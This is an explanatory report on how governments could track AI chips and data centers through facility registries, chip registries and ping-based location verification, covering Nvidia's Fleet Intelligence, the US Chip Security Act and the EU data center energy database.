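# Registering data centers and tracking AI chips: what each shows an overseer of computing power

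## What a facility registry records and what a chip record shows

AI chips are processors designed for the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run machine-learning models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, including the H100, which researchers use as a standard measure of computing power. Developers of the largest models connect thousands of these chips in data centers, which are buildings or parts of buildings that mainly house computers. A government that wants to know who holds this computing power can list the buildings or list the chips. How well one list can substitute for the other depends on what happens to the chips after the first entry.

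### Why overseers count chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why hardware is better suited to oversight than the other ingredients of AI. Large-scale work takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it detectable. A seller can withhold a physical chip from a buyer, whereas anyone who has a dataset or a trained model can copy it. Computing power comes in units that people can measure and report. And a few firms dominate the key steps of production, so an overseer can start counting chips at a small number of factories.

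Export control is the most immediate use for the count. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, tries to prevent diversion, which is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export permission does not cover. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concluded that smuggling into China had likely reached a scale that significantly undermines the US restrictions. Researchers who design international limits on AI training also want the count, because a state can hardly show that its chips are being used harmlessly until the other side knows where they are.

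Chips are only a proxy for what a developer can build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that training algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. An overseer therefore needs to track smaller and smaller holdings of chips, including some that once looked too small to list.

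### From the designer to the user

Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies fabricate them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants worldwide that matter for AI chips. Server makers mount the finished chips on boards and build them into servers and racks. Distributors and system integrators may handle the equipment before it reaches the buyer, which could be a cloud company, an AI developer or a telecoms operator. The buyer may run its own data center or rent floor space and power in someone else's. It may use the chips itself or rent them out over the internet.

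Several parties can have a claim on the same hardware. The owner holds title to the chips, the operator runs the building, a tenant rents space in it, and the user runs work on the chips. At a big cloud company, the owner and the operator are often the same firm, and the user is a customer who may be in another country. A neocloud, a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, may keep its chips in someone else's building. Both kinds of company buy the newest equipment. In August 2026, Nvidia listed the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius beside Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle as partners already running racks of its latest generation.

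The chip designer sees only part of this chain. Nvidia's annual filing for fiscal 2026 lists distributors, server manufacturers, cloud providers, AI model makers and system integrators among its direct customers, and for some sales the company can only estimate where the end customers are. It estimates, for instance, that 76% of data-center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan went to end customers based in the United States and Europe. An executive at a server manufacturer told *The Economist* ("How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear") that verifying every end user properly is "practically impossible". US rules require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, but C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, finds in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that enforcement gaps remain and calls for stricter verification by intermediaries.

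The Wall Street Journal traced one chain that has most of these links. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Nvidia sold chips in California to Aivres, which builds AI servers. A company in Jakarta came to operate the finished racks, and INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to them. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia...* names the Indonesian buyer as the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison and puts the price of the 32 racks at around $100 million. Lawyers say the arrangement is legal, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia was three steps removed from the users of its chips, and no step required anyone to hide a chip.

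### Two registries

A facility registry is an official list of data centers or computing clusters, with their location, operator and capacity. In Scher and Thiergart's version, operators register with a central regulator once a data center passes a power threshold. Their example is 1 MW, which they equate with roughly 1,000 H100s, and they expect thousands or tens of thousands of data centers worldwide to pass it. Their registry would also include data centers that hold no AI chips but could later be converted. An entry is therefore stronger evidence that a site could hold AI chips than that it does.

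Power links the two kinds of list. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s use about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes. That is 1.2 kW per chip, including its share of the server and other supporting equipment. Their figure for 100,000 H100s, about 130 MW, comes to 1.3 kW per chip. At 1.2 kW each, 1 MW supplies about 830 chips, so the 1,000 in their example is a round number.

Computing power per watt also improves with each generation of hardware. Scher and Thiergart cite a rate of about 1.6 times a year. If that pace holds, a site just under a 1 MW threshold could hold about four times as much computing power after three years, and its operator would still not have to report it. A regulator who prefers a power threshold for its simplicity therefore has to keep lowering it to cover sites with the same computing power.

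A chip registry lists individual AI chips by serial number and records the owner and location of each. Scher and Thiergart would have chip owners or data center operators tell a central regulator which chips they own and where those chips are, and update the entry with the new owner and location at every sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) extends the record to cover a chip's whole life, from fabrication through deployment to destruction, and compares it to how states account for nuclear material.

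A chip registry could use the unique numbers that manufacturers already put on advanced chips, which a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk describes as relatively hard to remove. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are not robust against a determined state, and that a chip would need a better protected identity, such as a secret cryptographic key. A printed number may still be enough to catch a reseller who fails to report a sale. Scher and Thiergart rate both registries as highly feasible within a year, though they attach low confidence to most of their ratings and assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001.

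If the rule requires a new entry only when chips are sold, an owner can move chips from one of its buildings to another and the old address stays on file. A later design by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, closes this gap. It drafts a treaty in which states would keep one register of clusters with the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnects of the chips. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, domestic or international. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the treaty body had certified their destruction. This combines a facility registry and a chip registry in one document, but it would be more intrusive than any export-control office is today.

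### Checking an entry against the world

Both lists consist of statements by interested parties. Location verification is any check that a chip is at its recorded location, such as a physical inspection or a signal from the chip. Inspectors can visit a data center, count the chips and match a random sample of identifiers against the list, and cameras can be used to detect removals between visits. For a remote check, a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. Scher and Thiergart considered inspections technically possible immediately but politically difficult, and in 2024 they estimated that remote checks secure enough to withstand attack by a state were at least two years away.

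This kind of check requires a record of where each chip should be. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) said that BIS had no reliable way of knowing this, and called it a primary enforcement problem. If no one has recorded that a chip belongs in Malaysia, an inspector who finds it in Singapore can't tell from its location whether it was smuggled. CNAS therefore proposed starting with a registry, requiring owners to report when they resell, lose or destroy a chip, and adding random inspections. Every two weeks, BIS would randomly select chip identifiers, and the owners would have to produce those chips at short notice, possibly by mailing them to a US commercial office in the region.

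The number of inspections is surprisingly small. Suppose smugglers have taken $N$ chips out of a stock of $S$. One random draw misses all of them with probability $1 - N/S$, and $n$ draws miss them with probability of about $(1 - N/S)^n$. To be confident with probability $p$ that a loss of that size would have come to light, an inspector needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-N/S)}$$

Detecting a loss of 10,000 chips from a stock of 1 million with 90% confidence takes 229 random inspections. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one chip in 2,000. The sample includes only chips in the registry, so no number of inspections will find a chip that its first owner never reported. The method is also not designed to detect small losses, which CNAS accepts because a large AI cluster needs many thousands of chips.

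### Where, who, and what together

The coverage of INF Tech shows how easily the location of chips can be confused with control over them. PC Gamer describes the chips as making "their way to China". Tom's Hardware reports that an Indonesian company operates them and the Shanghai startup gains access. On that account, the user was in China but the hardware was not. A regulator who asks only "did the chips go to China?" will get a different answer depending on whether the question is about location or control. Neither answer would establish what the chips can do in combination.

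| Question | Facility registry | Chip registry | Location verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Sites that could hold them | A recorded place for each chip | Whether the chip is at the recorded place |
| Who controls them? | The operator of the building | The owner of each chip | Nothing |
| What can they do together? | A site's capacity, which caps the total there | Number and type of chips; their connections only if the form asks | Nothing directly |

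Both registries are weakest at showing who controls the computing power. A registry of owners lists who holds legal title, and a registry of sites lists who runs the building. As Scher and Thiergart define them, neither has a field for the tenant or for the user who rents the chips remotely. A regulator could add those fields, but customers can change within hours, too quickly for a quarterly form to track.

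It is harder still to tell whether chips can work together as one machine, which depends on the network between them. The Asterisk essay observes that a company that owns many chips may have spread them over many small projects, so the ownership total does not reveal whether it is doing a single large training run. An address is no better a guide, because computing power can be treated as a single system, which Sastry and colleagues call a "cluster," even when its parts are far apart. The prospect of training across many sites is a main reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings.

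Scher and colleagues wrote this into their definition of a "covered chip cluster", the unit that states would have to declare. A covered chip cluster is any set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, provided that the chips are in the same place, have more than 25 Gbit/s of total bandwidth between machines, or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 1.2 kW each, they draw about 19 kW, roughly a fiftieth of the 1 MW threshold in the earlier proposal. A single rack in the Jakarta case would exceed the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

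### Substitutes or complements

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, examines whether technical controls inside chips can substitute for enforcement by institutions. A narrower question is whether the two registries can substitute for each other. They are substitutes if an overseer would catch the same events with either one, and complements if each catches what the other misses or if comparing them reveals something that neither shows alone. The answer may differ from event to event, so a general verdict on registries is of little use. It helps to assume at first that people file honestly and on time, and then consider what happens when they do not.

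By comparing a facility registry with a chip registry, an inspector can identify sites to visit even when neither list looks odd by itself. If the facility registry lists a data center with 6 MW of capacity and the chip registry places 2,000 H100s at the same address, those chips account for 2.4 MW. The other 3.6 MW could be ordinary servers, empty halls or 3,000 unregistered chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a related check called power accounting, in which an inspector compares the power the declared chips should draw with the power the building draws. They warn that this becomes difficult where old and new chips, or AI and other computers, share a site.

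Auditors use the term reconciliation for comparing two sets of records, and a physical count where possible, to find and explain differences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors reconcile the production logs of chip factories, facility records, customs and shipping documents, and the purchase and deployment data of large cloud companies. A difference is a reason to ask questions, but many differences will have ordinary explanations, such as a late form or a mistyped serial number.

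Four kinds of event test the registries in this way. The simplest is movement, when a chip leaves its recorded place, whether or not it is sold. The second is storage, when a chip sits switched off in a warehouse or an unfinished hall but remains available. The third is reassembly, when chips that once formed one cluster are used at several sites, each perhaps too small to require registration. The fourth is a change of owner or user, which can happen without moving any chips.

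## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

The simplest of these events, a chip leaving its recorded place, got a lot of attention in Washington at the end of 2026. On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software reports where a customer's chips are running. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some way of verifying that nobody has diverted an exported chip. Both start from the chips rather than from a list of buildings, and the most promising measurement for both is the time a chip takes to answer a signal.

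### Timing a reply

In ping-based location verification, the server at a known place is the landmark. It sends the chip a fresh random number and notes the time. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it alone holds and sends it back. The landmark notes the time again and checks the signature, so another computer that happens to be closer can't answer in the chip's place. The interval is the round-trip time, and because no signal outruns light, it sets a ceiling on the distance:

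$$d \le v \times \frac{t}{2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance, $v$ the speed of the signal and $t$ the round-trip time. The formula halves $t$ because the signal travels out and back. The time the chip takes to compute its signature lengthens $t$ and raises the upper limit on $d$, so it can't make a distant chip look close.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia, the example that researcher Erich Grunewald uses in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A landmark server in Kuala Lumpur pings the chip and gets a valid reply after 10 ms. The signal covered at most 2,000 km in that time, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,750 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 37 ms.

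| City | Distance from Kuala Lumpur | Fastest possible reply through fiber | Does a 10 ms reply rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | about 315 km | about 3 ms | No |
| Jakarta | about 1,180 km | about 12 ms | Yes, narrowly |
| Hong Kong | about 2,500 km | about 25 ms | Yes |
| Shanghai | about 3,750 km | about 37 ms | Yes |

The answer for Jakarta depends on the signal speed used in the formula. Radio signals travel through air at close to 300 km per millisecond, and a verifier who wants a maximum distance that holds for any connection has to use that speed. The same 10 ms reply then means the chip could be up to 1,500 km away, far enough to include Jakarta, although a reply from Shanghai would still take 25 ms. A verifier could instead assume the slower speeds of ordinary internet traffic. This gives a smaller circle, but a chip with an unusually fast connection could be outside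 it.

A quick reply proves that a chip is near, but little can be learned from a slow one. A reply after 45 ms shows only that the chip is within 4,500 km, a circle that contains both Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai, and the delay may just come from a congested network. A rule based on pings therefore works best if the owner has to show a fast reply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly describes the method as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are. It adds that a change in a chip's usual reply time can hint that someone has moved it, though a change in the network could have the same effect.

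More landmarks narrow down the chip's location. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a system with reference servers around the world, where the chip must be in the overlap of all the circles. But even with a good set of landmarks, it is hard to tell one building from another in the same region. The centers of Singapore and Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait, are roughly 25 km apart. Moving a chip from one to the other crosses a national border but changes the round trip by at most a quarter of a millisecond, which everyday congestion can easily hide. The 10 ms reply to Kuala Lumpur fits a data center in either city equally well.

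IAPS estimates that timing methods can locate a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. Placing a chip within 10 km requires a reply within 0.1 ms, so the landmark would have to be very close to the chip. Satellite positioning is precise to a few meters in good conditions, but IAPS says it is cheap to fake, and Transformer notes that its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center.

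The limits on precision matter less when the goal is only to show that a chip is outside a restricted country. This is easier than finding a chip anywhere in the world, securely and without special assumptions, which still has several unresolved difficulties. IAPS thinks the easier check is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. It works through an example using real ping data for Japan and China, and estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

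### Who knows where the chip should be

Like any location check, a ping requires someone to keep a record of where each chip belongs and compare it with the replies. A September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, gives as much weight to this job as to the technology.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* judges the available methods on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It finds pings and physical inspections the most feasible. CSET rates pings as more robust than other geolocation methods, inventory software, and inspections by video or mail. Its preference for pings over mail inspections counts against the mail-in option in CNAS's 2023 plan. Pings are also more cost-effective than physical inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows.

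CSET prefers a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. To see why this should work better than inspections alone, suppose smugglers have taken 100 of 100,000 tracked chips, and those 100 no longer answer pings. Another 900 are silent for innocent reasons, such as repairs. An inspector who draws chips at random from all 100,000 needs 2,302 draws for a 90% chance of picking at least one smuggled chip, but only 22 if drawing from the 1,000 silent chips. This advantage depends on smuggled chips falling silent or answering too slowly, and it disappears if someone can fake convincing replies.

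Visits have weaknesses too. In March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that people in one smuggling scheme used replica servers to mislead inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). If the allegation is true, inspectors have to check the identity of the chips as well as count the servers. One way to check identity would be to get a signed reply from each chip.

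CSET recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing each chip's intended location and reporting when the chip is somewhere else, even after several sales. If this duty passed from owner to owner, one careless or dishonest reseller could leave a chip untracked. The entity could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, but each would start at a disadvantage. BIS lacked a reliable record in 2023, Nvidia sees only part of the supply chain, and a third party would have to get its data from both of them.

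CSET has a clearer preference about who should run the servers that send the pings and collect the reports. It favors a third party certified by BIS to avoid conflicts of interest, since a chip designer that ran them would be looking for evidence against its own customers.

CSET in effect describes a chip registry that also lists where each chip is allowed to be. IAPS also wants to combine a registry with location checks, and expects that a central registry would make faking locations at scale impractical for most actors other than states. A facility registry could also help, though neither group bases its case on one. If a regulator knows where the large data centers are, it can place landmarks close to them and shrink the circle within which each chip could be.

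CSET expects location verification to generate leads and raise the costs of smuggling, and it calls the cost of verification "feasible but non-trivial". That sounds higher than IAPS's figure of $1 million, but the two don't necessarily conflict, since IAPS priced only software pings and CSET's design includes inspections. But CSET also warns that the shortcomings of tracking are significant enough to limit its net value and have had too little attention so far. It would therefore let each company choose its own method at first. After a testing period, BIS could mandate whichever approach had worked best, or leave the choice open.

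### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia already offers software that resembles part of this design. In December 2025 it was showing customers optional software that used communication delays with Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The software became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, and Exame reports that it is free for owners and operators of data center GPUs and for customers who rent them.

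The operator of a data center installs a small software agent on its servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the agent as open source and says it reads measurements without changing anything and sends them to an Nvidia cloud service. The agent works with three generations of chips: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also supports attestation, a cryptographic check that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact.

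Most of what the tool reports has little to do with smuggling. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, lists power draw, heat, processor and memory use, and the performance of the links between machines. The operator sees these on a dashboard that shows each GPU's location and has views from the global level down to the individual server. Data center operators have good reasons to want such a tool, which may have helped Nvidia get it onto so many machines. The tool cannot switch a chip off.

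CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which relays reporting by The Register, explains how this could serve an export-control audit. Each data center GPU carries a digital certificate from the factory. The software uses that certificate to sign its measurements, including the network delay, and Nvidia and BIS can compare the result with the data center named on the export permit. The signature is good evidence of which chip is replying, but the article claims more about location than timing can support. A delay can show that a chip is still in the right part of the world. Nvidia would need other evidence, such as a visit, to show that it is still in the right building.

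Nvidia made the tool compulsory in two steps. In early November 2026, it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report, links this requirement to smuggling routes through the region and to investigations of the Singapore company Megaspeed, which denies any wrongdoing. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

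Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that the company gave no total, so outsiders can't work out the share covered. A number Nvidia gave for another purpose allows a very rough estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that after the security firm Lava found 32 restricted chips on the network of state-owned China Telecom, Nvidia called smuggling a nonfactor and said that tens of millions of its GPUs were in service in approved countries. If that means at least 20 million, Fleet Intelligence covers half a percent or less. The larger number may include many GPUs that no export rule restricts, in which case the relevant share is higher.

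Nvidia has disclosed neither its procedures for enforcing the mandate nor any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid adds that there is no timetable and no description of how an auditor would verify a location. When the Southeast Asian rule came in, it was also unclear whether existing partners had to enroll. Without a stated penalty, it is hard to judge how binding the requirement is. Nvidia's most obvious option is to stop selling to a company that refuses, but that would not affect the chips the company already has.

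Reports also differ on how much Nvidia can see. Jacobs writes that the company can tell when a chip turns up in a prohibited region. Tom's Hardware says that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. The difference matters for enforcement because, if customers control the location data, Fleet Intelligence helps honest companies prove their compliance but gives an overseer little information about the others. Jacobs drew a similar conclusion about the original, voluntary version, which operators could decline to install.

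### What the Chip Security Act would require

A law could apply to companies that decline. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's summary, that first version would require chips in two export-control categories to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main clauses. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a chip security mechanism for covered chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. It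 can be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and the definition expressly includes periodic on-site audits or inventories at the user's approved destination.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals as the permitted methods. By Rehman's reading, any one of them is enough, and Commerce decides which. An attestation is a statement by the company that its chips are where they should be. If Commerce accepted attestations alone, the law would create something close to a chip registry that nobody checks, whereas requiring pings backed by inspections would come close to CSET's design.

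Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, has two complaints about the text. The first is the word "periodic", because the text doesn't require random visits and an owner who can predict an inspection has time to prepare. Spot-check calculations raise the same worry, since they assume that the people holding the chips can't predict which ones will be checked. Rehman also complains that the deadlines are too long and that the 2025 version had shorter ones. A year does, however, match what some specialists consider practical. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar's IAPS guide for policymakers, lists methods that a government could put in place in about that time.

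The bill gives regulators no power over the chip itself. IAPS had suggested that regulators might one day disable or slow down a chip whose location they could not verify. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's capability, such as a kill switch or geofencing. An alarm under the Act would therefore lead to an investigation, while the chip kept working.

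By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. The Senate had put a companion version into its annual defense bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to keep it in the final package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that the text had changed little and that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve it. The package still had to pass, but Congress has passed an annual defense bill every year for half a century. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, described its aim as tagging every chip that leaves the United States so that the government can tell which country it goes to. A ping can identify the country fairly well, except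 near borders.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an earlier BIS authorization that required trusted foreign buyers to be able to show that chips had stayed in the intended country. BIS listed timing-based verification as one way to show this. The authorization ended when BIS rewrote its chip rules in November 2026 and removed its special category for data centers, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

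"Untested" is a better description, though it is now dated. Dorsey mentions in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that developers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s, and Nvidia's own software has been on the market since May. Those trials involved willing participants, so they provide limited evidence of how the method would work against an owner with a strong reason to cheat. One known concern is that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to compromise its secret key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel tested an alternative that recognizes each GPU by its hardware characteristics. It was up to 100% accurate in small-scale tests.

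Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him location checks were feasible. He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America, which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that the company never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand and he supports the bill, so it would not settle much by itself. Less than three weeks later, however, Nvidia told neoclouds around the world to install a tool that verifies the location of chips, which is hard to reconcile with the view that location checks are "infeasible" in general.

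A more serious objection is that even a feasible check may be the wrong tool. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill fails to match the complexity of how companies build, deploy and move chips. Supporters mostly answer that it doesn't have to be perfect. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software pings are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but considers them a cheap deterrent in the meantime, especially for large data centers, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. CAIS Action Fund stresses that the bill is flexible, since a data center with no outside connection can have audits instead of pings. These replies are convincing for big clusters in restricted countries, but weaker for a few dozen chips or for chips that change users without moving.

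Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) warns about lost American sales. Its author voted as a congressman for a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and he fears the same will happen with chips. He notes that China's Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite case is a fair warning about rules that make American goods a nuisance to buy. But the Huawei figures come from a market where Washington already restricts the best American chips, so they don't show that a buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf would switch suppliers over a location check. That buyer might welcome a check if it made export permission easier to get. IAPS thinks good verification could reduce the need for bans on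 whole countries.

### Chips that do not answer

A chip can reply to a ping only when it is switched on and connected. During shipment it is neither, and this is also when a smuggler has the best chance of diverting it. For that stage, US authorities have secretly put tracking devices into selected shipments they considered at high risk of diversion, according to two people quoted in Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. The devices track the box, and they cover only shipments under investigation.

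A chip that doesn't report after delivery may be waiting for installation, broken, in another country, or in a data center that its operator has cut off from the internet for security. IAPS lists chips that stop reporting among the signs worth investigating, but an overseer who suspects every such chip will mostly find spare parts and unfinished data halls. A record of the chip's intended location is useful here too, because it gives an inspector an address to visit.

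The Lava case had the opposite problem. The firm could identify 32 chips on China Telecom's network from data that their monitoring software exposed, but could not say where the chips physically were. If that data included serial numbers, a chip registry could in principle have shown who bought the chips and where they should have been.

The cheapest remote check, which times chips' replies, also misses short moves. If an owner takes 2,000 chips from one data center in Johor to another 20 km away, the reply times stay within their normal range. A facility registry would not show the move either, since both buildings keep the same operator and the same capacity. A chip registry would show it only if the owner reported it or an inspector came to count the chips. The move doesn't matter under a rule about which country the chips are in, but it breaches a permit that names one data center.

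Pings are least informative about who uses or owns a chip. Trading Center gives the hypothetical case of an operator that rents out a server abroad to an authorized customer and later gives a different customer access to it. Because the server doesn't move, its replies still come from the same chip after the same number of milliseconds, and a visiting inspector would find every serial number in place. Selling the whole company wouldn't change the measurements either. Nvidia seems to accept this, since it says it is separately applying the new US rules on remote access, which concern the customer rather than the server's location. To check compliance with those rules, an overseer would need the operator's customer records.

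## The EU data center database and the lapsed US cluster reporting rule

An overseer can use an operator's customer records only if it knows which operator to ask. A facility registry can identify the operator, even before the first chip arrives. The European Union has run such a registry since September 2024, although it built the database to study energy use, not AI. Operators of even fairly small sites have to report, but they do so long after the fact. In October 2023, the United States ordered a system that would have required companies to report in advance, but only about enormous AI clusters. It abandoned the system within 15 months.

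### What European operators report

The Energy Efficiency Directive, an EU law from 2023, requires member states to make data centers disclose their energy performance. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. Operators must report on data centers with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW, measured as the sum of the nominal demand of all the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. At 1.2 kW per H100, 500 kW can power about 420 chips. The threshold is half the one in Scher and Thiergart's proposed registry, but 420 chips is about 26 times the 16-chip limit in the later draft treaty.

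Operators file a separate report for each physical location, or for each data center if several share a campus. The first part of the form covers the site's name, its type, the month it began operating, the names and contact details of its owner and operator, and how much backup its power and cooling systems have. The form records the location only as the code of a local administrative unit, usually a municipality, so an inspector would have to contact the operator to find the building.

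Most of the second part concerns energy and water. Operators report installed IT power, floor area, total energy use, the energy used by IT equipment alone, water, waste heat, refrigerants and renewable power. The few fields that describe the computing more directly are server capacity, storage capacity in petabytes, and the volume and bandwidth of data traffic in and out.

The server capacity field reveals little about an AI server's GPUs. It records a score on SERT, a standard benchmark for ordinary servers, and operators may look up that score in a table of part numbers for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every server. Uptime Institute (2025), a company that certifies data centers and advises their operators, asked the Commission for separate entries for CPU and GPU servers. Operators also only have to report capacity for servers installed after the regulation took effect. EUDCA's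 *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data center industry's association, gives that date as 6 June 2024, well after H100s came on the market.

Data is hardest to collect in colocation data centers, where customers bring their own servers. The operator has to collect the customers' figures and add them up, a duty that Uptime Institute says has "proved to be unworkable". It cites Equinix, a large colocation company, which advised its customers to report performance per watt even though the field is for total performance, which makes the sum meaningless. Another operator considered sending its customers a general letter and hoping that nobody would answer.

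### Who files and who can see the data

The first reports were due on 15 September 2024. Since 2025 the deadline has been 15 May each year, and each report covers the previous calendar year. About 770 data centers, roughly 36% of those eligible, reported in the first round, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, which summarizes a Commission study from 2025. That implies around 2,140 eligible sites, of which nearly 1,400 did not report. The total is an estimate, but even with a generous allowance for error, more eligible sites are missing from the registry than are in it.

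Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) concludes that worries about confidentiality compromised the next round of reports, in 2025. It adds that data from the Netherlands, the first member state to publish, showed persistent quality problems. Uptime Institute has some reason to be critical of the scheme, because its clients include the companies that have to file. However, the Commission's own numbers support its concerns about coverage.

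The Commission can see every report, and a member state can see the reports from its own territory. Both must keep data about individual sites confidential. The public gets totals for each country and for the EU, including the number of data centers in five size categories. The largest category starts at 10 MW, so it includes both a site with enough power for about 8,300 H100s and one with enough for 100,000.

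Journalists have tried to fill this gap. *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) describes a list of around 2,900 active and planned data centers in 32 countries. Investigate Europe and its partners compiled the list from commercial sources, operators' statements, national databases, planning documents and satellite images. The group and its partners also reported that Microsoft, Amazon and others had successfully lobbied the Commission to keep site-level data confidential. The list can't be compared directly with the EU's 770 entries, since it includes countries outside the EU and about 800 unfinished sites. Officials could still use it to look for missing reports, because the operator of an active EU site on the list that draws more than 500 kW and has no entry in the database is probably required to report to the Commission.

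### The 2026 changes

On 21 September 2026 the Commission published the final text of a second regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). It would give each reporting site a public label grading its energy and water use. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, had two months to examine the text before it could take effect, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres*. On 9 November Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026) still described it as a proposal.

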